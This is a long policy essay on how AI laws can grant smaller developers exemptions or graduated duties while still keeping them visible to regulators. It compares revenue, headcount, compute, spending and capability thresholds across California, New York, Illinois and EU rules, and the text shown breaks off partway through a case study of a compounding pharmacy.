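# Exemptions and graduated duties for smaller AI developers: how to draft relief that keeps a path to oversight

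## What relief for small AI developers is, and five ways to write it

Relief for small developers is the part of an AI law that spares smaller companies some of the duties that larger ones carry, or gives them more time or a cheaper way to comply. A developer here is whoever trains an AI model, usually a company but sometimes a university or a few researchers. Legislatures write relief mainly because compliance costs money and small companies have less of it. But a developer's size is not a reliable guide to how dangerous its models are. A company with few staff and hardly any sales can, if investors pay for the computers, train a model about as capable as those of the largest firms. A drafter who grants relief to small companies therefore also has to ask how a public authority would find such a company.

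Four AI laws matter most to a drafter in December 2026. The first is the 2024 EU AI Act, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended with effect from 27 July, partly to reduce paperwork for smaller firms. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no law overriding the state laws; a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still pending in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Older rules on medicines, diagnostic tests, toys, food and chemicals provide a longer record of how relief for small firms works in practice.

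### What a developer has to do, and what it costs

The three American laws address "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Four kinds of duty recur in these laws and, in other forms, in the European one.

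The most demanding duty is the safety framework, a public document in which a company sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it will do if it finds them, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). In California, a large company must also comply with its own framework, so it breaks the law if it breaks a promise made there.

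The documentation required for a model can be much lighter than the EU's technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, which must be detailed enough for an outside assessor to judge whether the system complies. The EU regulates these systems strictly because of their use or because they are a safety part of a regulated product. A basic Californian transparency report has seven items, including the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer.

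Incident reports describe serious events that have already happened, such as a death that resulted from a loss of control over a model. They go to a state office within days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. The last duty is the audit, in which an independent firm checks whether the company complied with the law. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

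These duties weigh more on a small firm because much of the work in a framework does not shrink with the company. Someone has to decide which abilities count as dangerous, design tests for them and write an emergency procedure, and a lawyer has to read the result. If this took, for illustration, $600,000 of staff time a year, it would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $600 million in revenue and 10 per cent at one with $6 million. An audit is also largely a fixed cost, because the auditor has to learn how the company's controls work however little the company sells.

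Differing state laws add a further fixed cost, because a developer has to review each one. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued on a panel in December that inconsistent requirements could fall particularly heavily on smaller businesses and might lead some services to withdraw from a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He represents companies that want one national standard, and the report of his remarks gives no figure for what compliance costs a small developer. CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if federal law displaced state AI laws, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that estimate doesn't measure small firms' compliance costs.

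The fixed-cost argument therefore seems right in direction, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. It is also much stronger for some duties than for others. A seven-item report might take an afternoon, and incident reporting takes almost no work until there is an incident, though the company does need some way to notice one. Drafters concerned about cost have good reason to relieve small firms of frameworks and audits, but little reason to relieve them of basic reports.

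### Training compute, and three things a law can regulate

Legislatures usually identify the models that worry them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without a pause, would take about 116 days to reach. The total includes any later training that the developer applies to an existing model. A model above the threshold is a frontier model, and anyone who has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer.

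Few developers are over the threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models over it now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, the group of developers will soon include smaller companies.

A law can attach its duties to a model, a developer or a use. Duties attached to a model depend on what the model is, whoever made it. The EU regulates general-purpose models this way, and reserves the heaviest duties for those with "systemic risk", a status it presumes above 10^25 operations. Duties attached to a developer depend on facts about the company. In the three states, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is a large frontier developer and has more duties than other frontier developers. Duties attached to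 a use depend on what the AI does, as in the EU's high-risk rules for recruitment software.

The same firm can face very different duties under different laws. A ten-person company that sells software for sorting job applications may have substantial duties under the EU's rules on use, even if it has never trained a large model. It would have none under New York's RAISE Act, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a business does not become a regulated developer merely by buying an ordinary AI application. Size is a fact about the developer, so a drafter who adds a small-firm clause to a law about models or uses adds a second test, unrelated to how dangerous the model or use is.

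### One duty, five tools

A hypothetical company has 25 staff and $4 million in yearly sales. Its investors give it enough money to rent ten thousand chips of the kind described above for four months, and it trains a model using just over 10^26 operations. The model writes software and answers biology questions about as well as the best models from firms a hundred times the company's size. Such a company is plausible because the size of a training run doesn't depend on headcount or sales. EU law would class it as an SME (a small or medium-sized enterprise) even if it had several hundred million euros in the bank, provided no larger group controls it. A firm with fewer than 250 staff qualifies if either its turnover or its balance sheet stays below the limit.

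Suppose a legislature requires anyone who trains a frontier model to publish a safety framework. It could soften that rule for the 25 people in five ways.

A *full exemption* puts a class of developers outside the law. The drafter writes that the act does not apply to developers with less than, say, $500 million in revenue. Our company then owes no framework, incident reports or anything else under the act.

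With *tiered duties*, every covered developer owes a basic set of duties, and those above a threshold owe more. If the framework is an upper-tier duty, a company below the threshold publishes a few facts about its model and reports incidents, but doesn't have to write a framework until it crosses the threshold. California, New York and Illinois all treat the framework this way.

*Deferred application* keeps the full duty but starts it later, either for everyone or for smaller firms. A clause might require developers with fewer than 250 staff to publish their frameworks only from January 2029. Illinois has deferred the framework duty even for large companies, which must comply from January 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

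Under *simplified compliance*, the company must produce the framework now, like everyone else, but may use a short form or do less testing to support it. The EU has chosen this approach for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. SMEs and small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, may fill in a simplified form, and the bodies that assess these systems must accept it.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a time-limited scheme in which an authority supervises a company's testing and suspends some penalties or rules. The company would show officials a draft framework, test the model under their supervision, and face no fine for gaps in the draft until the scheme ended.

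Drafters can combine these forms of relief. Illinois's audit rule combines tiers with a deferral: only large frontier developers need an auditor, and a company that has newly become large gets at least 90 days to hire one. A clause's effect also depends on more than its name. A deferral that covers every duty in the act is a full exemption until the date arrives. Officials who run a sandbox learn nothing about companies that don't apply, though they may learn a great deal about those that do. Drafters should also expect any clause with a threshold to give firms a reason to stay just below it.

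### Four tests of a path to oversight

A safe version of a tool, unlike a careless one, leaves a path to oversight. This means that the authority knows the developer exists, hears of incidents, can demand information, and can impose fuller duties without a new law. None of this requires the developer to take on full duties now.

They matter because companies of this kind can move faster than legislatures. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December, after months of uncertainty that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes. The act takes effect in January 2027, about a year and a half after the vote. In that time our 25 people could finish four consecutive four-month training runs. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to a three-year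 limit on state rules in a federal proposal, but the remark applies to any duty that only a new statute can change.

Officials can easily tell that a giant developer exists, but small companies are harder to find. New York has opened a registration portal, but only large frontier developers have to register. In California, a smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its own website when it releases a model to others, but it doesn't have to send the state a copy. If it keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish anything. An official could easily first hear of our company after its second or third model. A one-page notice with the company's name, address and estimated training compute would fix this with little effort.

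Incident reporting comes next because incidents are often the first outward sign that a model can do something its makers did not plan for. The California Legislature gave much the same reason in its findings, that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. All three states do fairly well on paper, since every frontier developer must report incidents whatever its revenue. But below 10^26 operations, California and Illinois only encourage reports. The list of reportable incidents consists mostly of deaths, injuries and realised catastrophes, so a near miss usually goes unreported. And the civil penalty in California's act falls only on large frontier developers, so a small company that fails to report has little to fear from that clause.

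The power to demand information lets officials find out what a developer has done between reports. If a company replaces its model every few months, its last published report may describe a model that customers no longer use, so officials need to be able to ask what the company has trained since and how the tests came out. California's act sets up channels for reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it has no clause that lets the office require a small developer to answer questions, though the attorney general may have such powers under other statutes. Illinois officials can ask to see an audit report, but only large developers have to commission one.

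Relief most often becomes permanent by accident when it fails the last test, whether fuller duties can apply without a new law. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions every year but cannot adopt them. New York gave its Department of Financial Services authority to make rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum reads as including the power to consider further reporting or publication requirements. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

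A fair objection to powers of this sort is that they create uncertainty. A small company and its investors want to know before a training run what duties they will have at the end of it, and they can't if an official can add duties at will. California's law reflects the same concern by requiring the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can tell, before it begins to train, which rules will apply to it. The fourth test still holds, but to meet it the act has to state what would trigger the fuller duties, who decides, and how long the company then has to comply.

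## Choosing the measure: revenue, staff, computing power or capability

An act that relieves small developers of duties has to define "small", and that definition determines which companies an authority will hear from. Drafters can base it on revenue, headcount, training compute, spending on compute or research, or what a model can do in tests.

In 2025 an expert working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom to advise California on frontier models pointed out that thresholds differ in how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of SB 53 sets out similar criteria for the state's own threshold. A measure can do well on all of these criteria and still miss the company that most needs oversight, so a drafter also has to ask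 which dangerous developers would fall outside it.

The 25-person company from the previous section has yearly sales of $4 million, but its training run would cost about $70 million. The run uses 10,000 chips for 116 days, or about 28 million chip-hours, at an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip-hour.

### Revenue and headcount

Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, and a rough guide to how many customers would suffer if its model failed. Accountants and tax authorities already check the figure. A statute can also count affiliates' revenue, as the three state laws do, so that a parent can't get relief by placing a large developer in a small subsidiary.

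The weakness of a revenue measure is delay, because the states count gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. If the 25 people release their model in January 2027 and take in $2 billion by December, they stay under the $500 million line until 1 January 2028. With four-month training runs, they could have finished almost three more models by then.

Measuring by revenue also misses a developer that gives away its model's weights, and one funded by investors while it prepares a product. Having no sales doesn't make either less dangerous. Giving away the weights may even be more dangerous, because the developer can't shut the model down afterwards.

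Headcount roughly measures a firm's capacity to handle paperwork, so it suits relief from paperwork duties. It is easy to check against payroll records, though contractors make the count less clear. Small-business status makes most sense in a law that regulates uses of AI, where thousands of ordinary firms may have duties. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, excluded users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small businesses (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

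For frontier models, headcount is probably the worst of the five measures. A training run needs chips and a small team of specialists, and developers are trying to automate much of that team's work. None of the three state frontier laws uses headcount.

### Training compute

Compute appealed to legislators because it seemed both easy to track and useful for predicting capability. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators can track the enormous quantities of chips and electricity that large training runs need, and "scaling laws" (regularities that link a model's performance to the resources spent on training it) let them predict roughly how capable the next model would be. A developer also knows its compute budget before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against the records of whoever rents out the chips. California's first frontier bill,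 SB 1047, would have made operators of computing clusters assess whether a customer intended to train a model the bill covered.

Counting operations is harder than it sounds, however. Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, list several questions that a statute has to settle. If a developer uses one model to write training text for another, do the operations used to write that text count? If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model goes on learning after release, does all the computing it does for customers count as training?

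The state laws settle one question about how to measure computing power by counting later training towards the total. This matters more than it once did. When compute thresholds first appeared, the usual view was that about 99 per cent of training compute went on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share used by later stages at 10 to 20 per cent. Where a law leaves such questions open, a developer near the threshold can choose the counting method that suits it, and two states with the same threshold may classify the same model differently.

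A training-compute threshold misses a dangerous developer that gets strong results from a modest training run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to work through a problem before answering. Such models do better the longer they run on a question, and training thresholds don't count that extra computation because it happens after training. A few months later the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models crossed 10^26 operations. A developer could also run hundreds of small models side by side, each below the threshold.

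The California working group concluded from difficulties like these that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for identifying developers that may deserve a closer look. This is a much more limited use than deciding which developers must have a safety framework.

### How fast a compute line ages

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, that takes about 1.3 years. A developer could then use 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that used to need 10^26, and training it would not make the developer a frontier developer in any of the three states.

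Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their 95 per cent interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, which means a tenfold fall takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. A sixfold annual fall is slightly faster than that range allows. If a capability takes 10^26 operations in December 2026, it would take 10^25 by spring 2028 with a sixfold annual fall, by January 2029 with a threefold one, and by around late 2030 at the slow end of the interval.

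Even that range is probably too narrow as a guide to danger. The evaluations measured how well models predict text, which isn't the same as how well they help someone build a weapon. The data also stop before reasoning models such as o1, and including their gains might raise the estimate of the recent rate. But a small company may not have the best methods, since the largest developers keep many of theirs secret.

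If the compute needed fell tenfold, the 25 people would need a thousand chips instead of ten thousand and would pay about $7 million. They would then not have to produce a transparency report or incident reports. A compute threshold can also become outdated before it takes effect. In the year and a half between the New York legislature's vote on the RAISE Act and the act's start date, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than fivefold at a threefold annual decline, and about sixteenfold at a sixfold annual decline.

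A compute threshold can also come to cover too many companies. As chips get cheaper, companies well behind the leaders can afford to cross it, and the authority spends its time on models that no longer stand out. The investor David Sacks raised this worry in October 2026 about a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which by his account treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. He wrote that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The arithmetic above supports his concern, since a great many start-ups could raise $7 million.

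The two complaints are compatible, but answering them would move the threshold in opposite directions. A threshold aimed at a fixed ability, such as giving a novice competent help with a pathogen, should fall as developers need fewer resources to build a system with that ability. One aimed at the unfamiliar behaviour of the newest systems should rise as those systems take more resources to build. One number can't do both, so a drafter has to decide which danger the threshold is for.

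### How the American lines moved

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. An amendment added the cost threshold after critics warned that falling prices would push a growing number of ordinary models over the compute threshold. The bill also covered companies that spent $10 million or more developing or modifying someone else's model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The 25 people would have had no duties under the bill, because their run cost $70 million. If chips had rented for $3.60 an hour instead of $2.50, the same run would have cost just over $100 million.

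Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to judging models by their cost and the number of computations. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

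The next bill, SB 53, did little about the smaller models. In early July 2025 it defined a large developer by compute alone, as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee took up the working group's warning that compute is an imperfect basis for coverage. The committee's remedy was to require that a large developer also have more than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had used the same figure nine days earlier in its own transparency proposal.

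The amendment would have spared start-ups, as the committee wanted, but it was an odd response to the working group. One problem with a compute threshold is that it misses capable models below the line, and adding a second condition with "and" can only make the covered group smaller. Small, efficient models would have remained exempt, and companies like the 25-person one, previously covered because of their compute, would have become exempt because of their low revenue.

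By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in late September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. It now determines only which frontier developers owe the upper-tier duties. The higher threshold therefore does less damage to oversight than the lower one would have, because frontier developers below it are still covered by the law.

As first signed, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including more than $5 million on one frontier model (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, or any model distilled from a frontier model.

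Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A compute threshold can miss such a model, so the clause covered it because of where its abilities came from. The Governor's amendment of March 2026 replaced the clause and the spending tests with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

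Dropping the distillation clause reduces the act's coverage, but by less than it first appears. The original act wouldn't have reached a start-up that spent $8 million distilling someone else's model and little else, because its total spending would have stayed below the $100 million threshold. The clause mostly covered small models from companies that already spent heavily. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, unless regulators decide to include the computing used to generate its training data with the larger model.

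The amendment brought the 25-person firm under the law as a frontier developer with basic duties. But it also left only those basic duties for a laboratory with $300 million of compute spending and no sales, which would have been a large developer under the first version. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the original test might have captured a broader set of companies than the revenue threshold does.

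### Regulating the company by what it spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in July 2025, while both states were still revising their bills. They argue that a statute should identify the companies it covers without referring to particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must be aimed at building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone.

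The case for regulating companies rather than models is partly practical. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do, and legislators who aren't engineers can follow it. A company-based law also doesn't need to define a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. It can require a company to disclose at regular intervals any new abilities it has found in its models.

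The rest of the case for regulating companies rather than models is that much of the risk doesn't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly autonomous model that knows nothing about dangerous biology and a much weaker one that does, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, which doesn't usually happen to a drug that has already left the factory.

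A developer might split its research budget among several companies to keep each below a spending threshold. One reply is that courts and regulators have long experience of treating such companies as one, for instance under the common-control tests of banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. This seems right for very large developers, but it would be less reassuring if the threshold were low enough to involve hundreds of firms.

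The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below any such line. They answer that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own regime. For companies below the line, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest a separate entity-based regime might work if only a manageable number of these companies posed a given risk, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long.

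That concession limits what a drafter of small-firm relief can take from the paper. A $1 billion spending threshold is a sensible way to decide which companies should face intensive supervision. But if the law applied only above that threshold, it would fully exempt the 25 people and any company that costs up to about fourteen times as much to run. Spending is a better measure than revenue in one respect, because it identifies a well-funded laboratory before its first sale. Auditors can check last year's research budget, but plans for the current year are harder to verify, and a company may not yet know them in January.

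Proposals in Washington have since combined spending with other tests, and whether the tests are joined by "and" or "or" matters as much as the figures. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an advocacy group, applies only to developers with both 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of spending on training in the past year. It is deliberately limited to a handful of well-resourced developers. The 25-person developer falls outside it because its spending is $30 million below the threshold.

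The FRONTIER Act, the House bill pending in late November, puts a developer in its "large" tier only if it has more than $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in expenditures (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The corresponding thresholds for its "very large" tier are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would fall outside the large tier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author, so these numbers may change.

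Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers of very large models if either their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would cover the same laboratory, provided the laboratory's model was large enough, but not the 25 people.

A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would also have set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three states have no such threshold for these developers. It would exempt a company with little revenue from even the basic duties, the reverse of what California achieved between July and September 2025.

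### Testing the model itself

Ideally, a drafter would measure whether a model can do something dangerous. Newsom raised the possibility in his veto message of judging a system's risks regardless of its cost. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models. A capability test would catch dangerous models even if they were distilled or cheap to build, and it wouldn't go out of date as a compute threshold does.

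Capability tests aren't ready to determine which companies the law covers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a blueprint that OpenAI had published that June, points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Even for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the methods are unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Their more serious point is that a company has a reason not to run a test if a bad result would bring it under the law.

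That incentive would matter less if CAISI ran the tests or the law punished developers for not testing, because ignorance would then be a poor defence. But officials can test only the models they know about. A capability trigger therefore works well for moving a known developer into a higher tier, but badly for finding developers in the first place. The EU roughly follows this order. It starts with compute, presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, and it can also designate models below that threshold.

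The cost of crossing a threshold affects how companies near it behave, whichever measure the drafter picks. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint promises not to burden start-ups but leaves its threshold undefined, and she calls the audit and evaluation duties a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier. She argues that whether the blueprint protects start-ups depends on where the threshold sits and who pays for compliance. A low threshold can be fair if little is required of companies that cross it, and a high one can be safe if companies below it must still make themselves known.

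| Measure | What it tracks | Who can check it | Dangerous developer it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance; loosely, number of customers | Tax authorities and auditors, a year late | A well-funded laboratory with no sales; a developer that gives its weights away |
| Headcount | Staff available for paperwork | Anyone with the payroll records | A small expert team with rented chips |
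| Training compute | Scale of the training run; capability, less and less well | Chip providers and auditors, if the law settles what counts | A developer of a distilled or very efficient model; one that relies on long running time or many small models |
| Spending on compute | Resources behind the training, at current chip prices | Auditors, from invoices | A company whose run falls just under the line, or whose chips got cheaper |
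| Spending on research | Scale of the whole company's effort | Auditors for past years; plans are harder | A cheap imitator of the leaders; a specialist with a narrow, dangerous model |
| Tested capability | The danger itself, as far as tests can show it | Government or independent evaluators with access to the model | A developer nobody knows about, or one that avoids testing |

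## Writing a full exemption

A drafter can write a full exemption in one sentence. In a law like California's, it might read:

> This Act does not apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of less than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

This sentence exempts the 25-person company from the entire act, which ends the two basic duties it now has in California, transparency reports and incident reports.

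A full exemption also removes two provisions that are easy to overlook. California forbids any frontier developer from making materially false statements about the catastrophic risk of its models, and it protects safety staff who report such a risk to the authorities. Neither provision is much of a burden on an honest company, and staff should have this protection even if their employer's revenue is low.

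The exempt company still has to obey the rest of the law. It can't commit fraud or break its contracts, and people its model injures can sue. But if Congress put the same sentence into an act that overrode the state frontier laws, the company would be exempt from those duties too, in all fifty states.

### The case for exempting small firms

*Does Size Matter?* (2004), by the law professor Bradford, gives a simple model of the common complaint about fixed costs. A rule costs each firm a fixed amount, FC, plus an amount that grows with the firm's size, α × size. The benefit of applying the rule to a firm is β × size, with no fixed part, because a factory that produces nothing causes no pollution. Cost exceeds benefit for every firm smaller than FC / (β − α), so the law should exempt those firms.

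Suppose a record-keeping rule costs a firm $60,000 a year plus $1 per customer, and prevents $4 of harm per customer. The break-even size is 60,000 / (4 − 1), or 20,000 customers. A firm with 5,000 customers would spend $65,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm. Applying the rule to that firm would cause a net loss to society of $45,000 a year, even if the rule's benefits far exceed its costs for large firms.

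The evidence on costs mostly supports the model's first half. Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, about 60 per cent more than larger firms. *Regulation and small business*, a literature survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska published by the Australian Treasury, also finds that uniform rules burden small firms more relative to their size.

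Bradford is cautious about such figures. Some come from firms, which have a political reason to exaggerate costs, and others from agencies, which have a reason to minimize them. Many of the laws behind the figures are already more lenient toward small firms, so comparing costs may understate the difference a uniform rule would make.

Supporters of exemption also worry about new firms. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, used nearly five decades of data on American industries and found that 10 per cent more regulatory restrictions went with about 0.5 per cent fewer small firms, with no similar change for large ones. The correlation is modest. In its 2024 "Little Tech Agenda", the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further, describing bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups and accusing large companies of using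 regulation to keep rivals out.

Bradford's model doesn't support an exemption merely because a rule would close some small firms. If applying the rule to a firm prevents more harm than it costs, the firm should comply or close. Firms may also have cheaper options. In one of his examples, five small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that prevents harm worth 90 at each firm. An exemption would seem justified if they stayed separate, but if they merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350 and prevent harm worth 450, so regulating them would produce a net gain of 50. Small firms can also buy compliance from a specialist who spreads the fixed cost over many clients, as small employers do when they buy a standard pension plan. A consultancy could similarly sell small AI developers a standard safety framework, though someone would still have to test each model.

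Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, so one short notice from each of their developers would add little work for an enforcement office. Exempting small firms so that scarce inspectors can focus on those that can do the most damage makes more sense where a rule covers thousands of firms. An exemption also takes staff time, because officials have to check that firms claiming it are entitled to it. Bradford counts this among the costs of any exemption, along with the effort firms spend working out whether they qualify or restructuring so that they do. He concludes that a small-firm exemption is worthwhile only if its savings exceed these costs.

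### Why harm may not shrink with the firm

Bradford wrote partly in answer to Richard Pierce, another law professor, who argued in 1998 that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation is meant to prevent. Pierce conceded that exemptions explain some of this, since an exempt firm has less reason to behave well, but he thought small firms would still cause a disproportionate share if every rule applied to them.

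Bradford replied that an exemption is justified even if Pierce is right. If small firms do more harm for their size, the benefit of regulating them rises steeply at first and then flattens. But the benefit still starts at zero, while the cost starts at FC, so for a small enough firm the cost must exceed the benefit. Pierce's argument can therefore support a lower cut-off, but not removing it. Bradford adds that even if a uniform rule does more good than harm, a rule that exempts the smallest firms might do better.

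The reply is sound for the rules Bradford had in mind, since a minimum wage has no benefit at a business with no employees. It fails for a frontier model if the law measures size by revenue, because regulating a company can have benefits even before it has any revenue. The 25-person company had the same model the day before its first sale as the day after, and a thief could have stolen the weights on either day.

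Bradford's remedy is for the law to measure size along whatever dimension makes regulation more beneficial, such as the quantity of pollutants for an environmental rule. A proxy like sales will do if it tracks that quantity closely and is easier to measure. Revenue is a poor proxy for a frontier model's danger, so a drafter can agree with all of Bradford's article and still reject the clause at the start of this section.

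A rough calculation supports exempting small developers from the framework much more strongly than exempting them from a notice. The illustrative framework costs a company $600,000 a year. If a catastrophe means $1 billion of damage, the lower limit in the state laws, the framework is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of one by 0.06 percentage points, or about one in 1,700. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that a document written by a few busy engineers does that. A one-page notice that costs $2,000 in staff time needs to reduce the chance by only one in 500,000. Neither figure changes with the company's revenue.

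In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), the economist Louis Kaplow writes that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because harmful work moves to them. He cites evidence that American air-quality rules shifted production towards small new plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air. He adds that fines and lawsuits work poorly on small firms, which often can't pay and have less reputation to lose. A company with $4 million in sales couldn't compensate the victims of a billion-dollar accident, so the right to sue is a weak substitute for the duties the exemption removes.

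Kaplow finds, surprisingly, that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold. A firm that is undecided between growing under the rules and staying small outside them earns the same profit either way, because the compliance cost it would save equals the profit it would lose on forgone sales, but its choice changes the harm to everyone else. Suppose the firm would sell 100 units under regulation, each doing $1 of harm, but would do $2 of harm per unit if exempt. Cutting output to 60 units to qualify would raise total harm from $100 to $120, while having to cut it to 40 would lower harm to $80, so society would gain from the firm staying small.

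The second outcome depends on a link between output and harm that an AI developer can break. A company could stay below a revenue threshold by giving its model away or delaying charging for it, which would make the model no safer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, from May 2025, notes that firms cluster just below the sizes at which relief ends.

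Groups that campaign for AI safeguards have mostly accepted that ordinary start-ups should be exempt. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which, like ARI's 2026 blueprint, set a spending threshold high enough to exempt the 25-person company. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed SB 1047, partly because the firm feared that large developers covered by the bill would stop publishing the models that start-ups build on. An exemption for small companies can't address that concern, because it arises from duties on large ones.

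### A pharmacy that became a drug factory

In compounding, a pharmacist mixes a drug for a particular patient, such as a liquid version of a tablet for a child who can't swallow one. Drug manufacturers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each new drug and must follow detailed federal rules for keeping their products clean and consistent. These requirements would make little sense for a single bottle, so in 1997 Congress exempted pharmacists who make a drug for an identified patient with a prescription, or who make limited quantities ahead of prescriptions they have good reason to expect. State pharmacy boards remained their main overseers.

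Bradford would have approved of the exemption because it depended on what kept the danger small, which was that a pharmacist who contaminates one patient's bottle harms only that patient.

The New England Compounding Center opened in Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1998 with an ordinary state pharmacy licence. Within a few years it was doing a manufacturer's work outside the rules for manufacturers, shipping injectable drugs in bulk to hospitals and clinics around the country. Massachusetts required a prescription for every patient, but federal prosecutors later showed that staff had filled orders under invented names.

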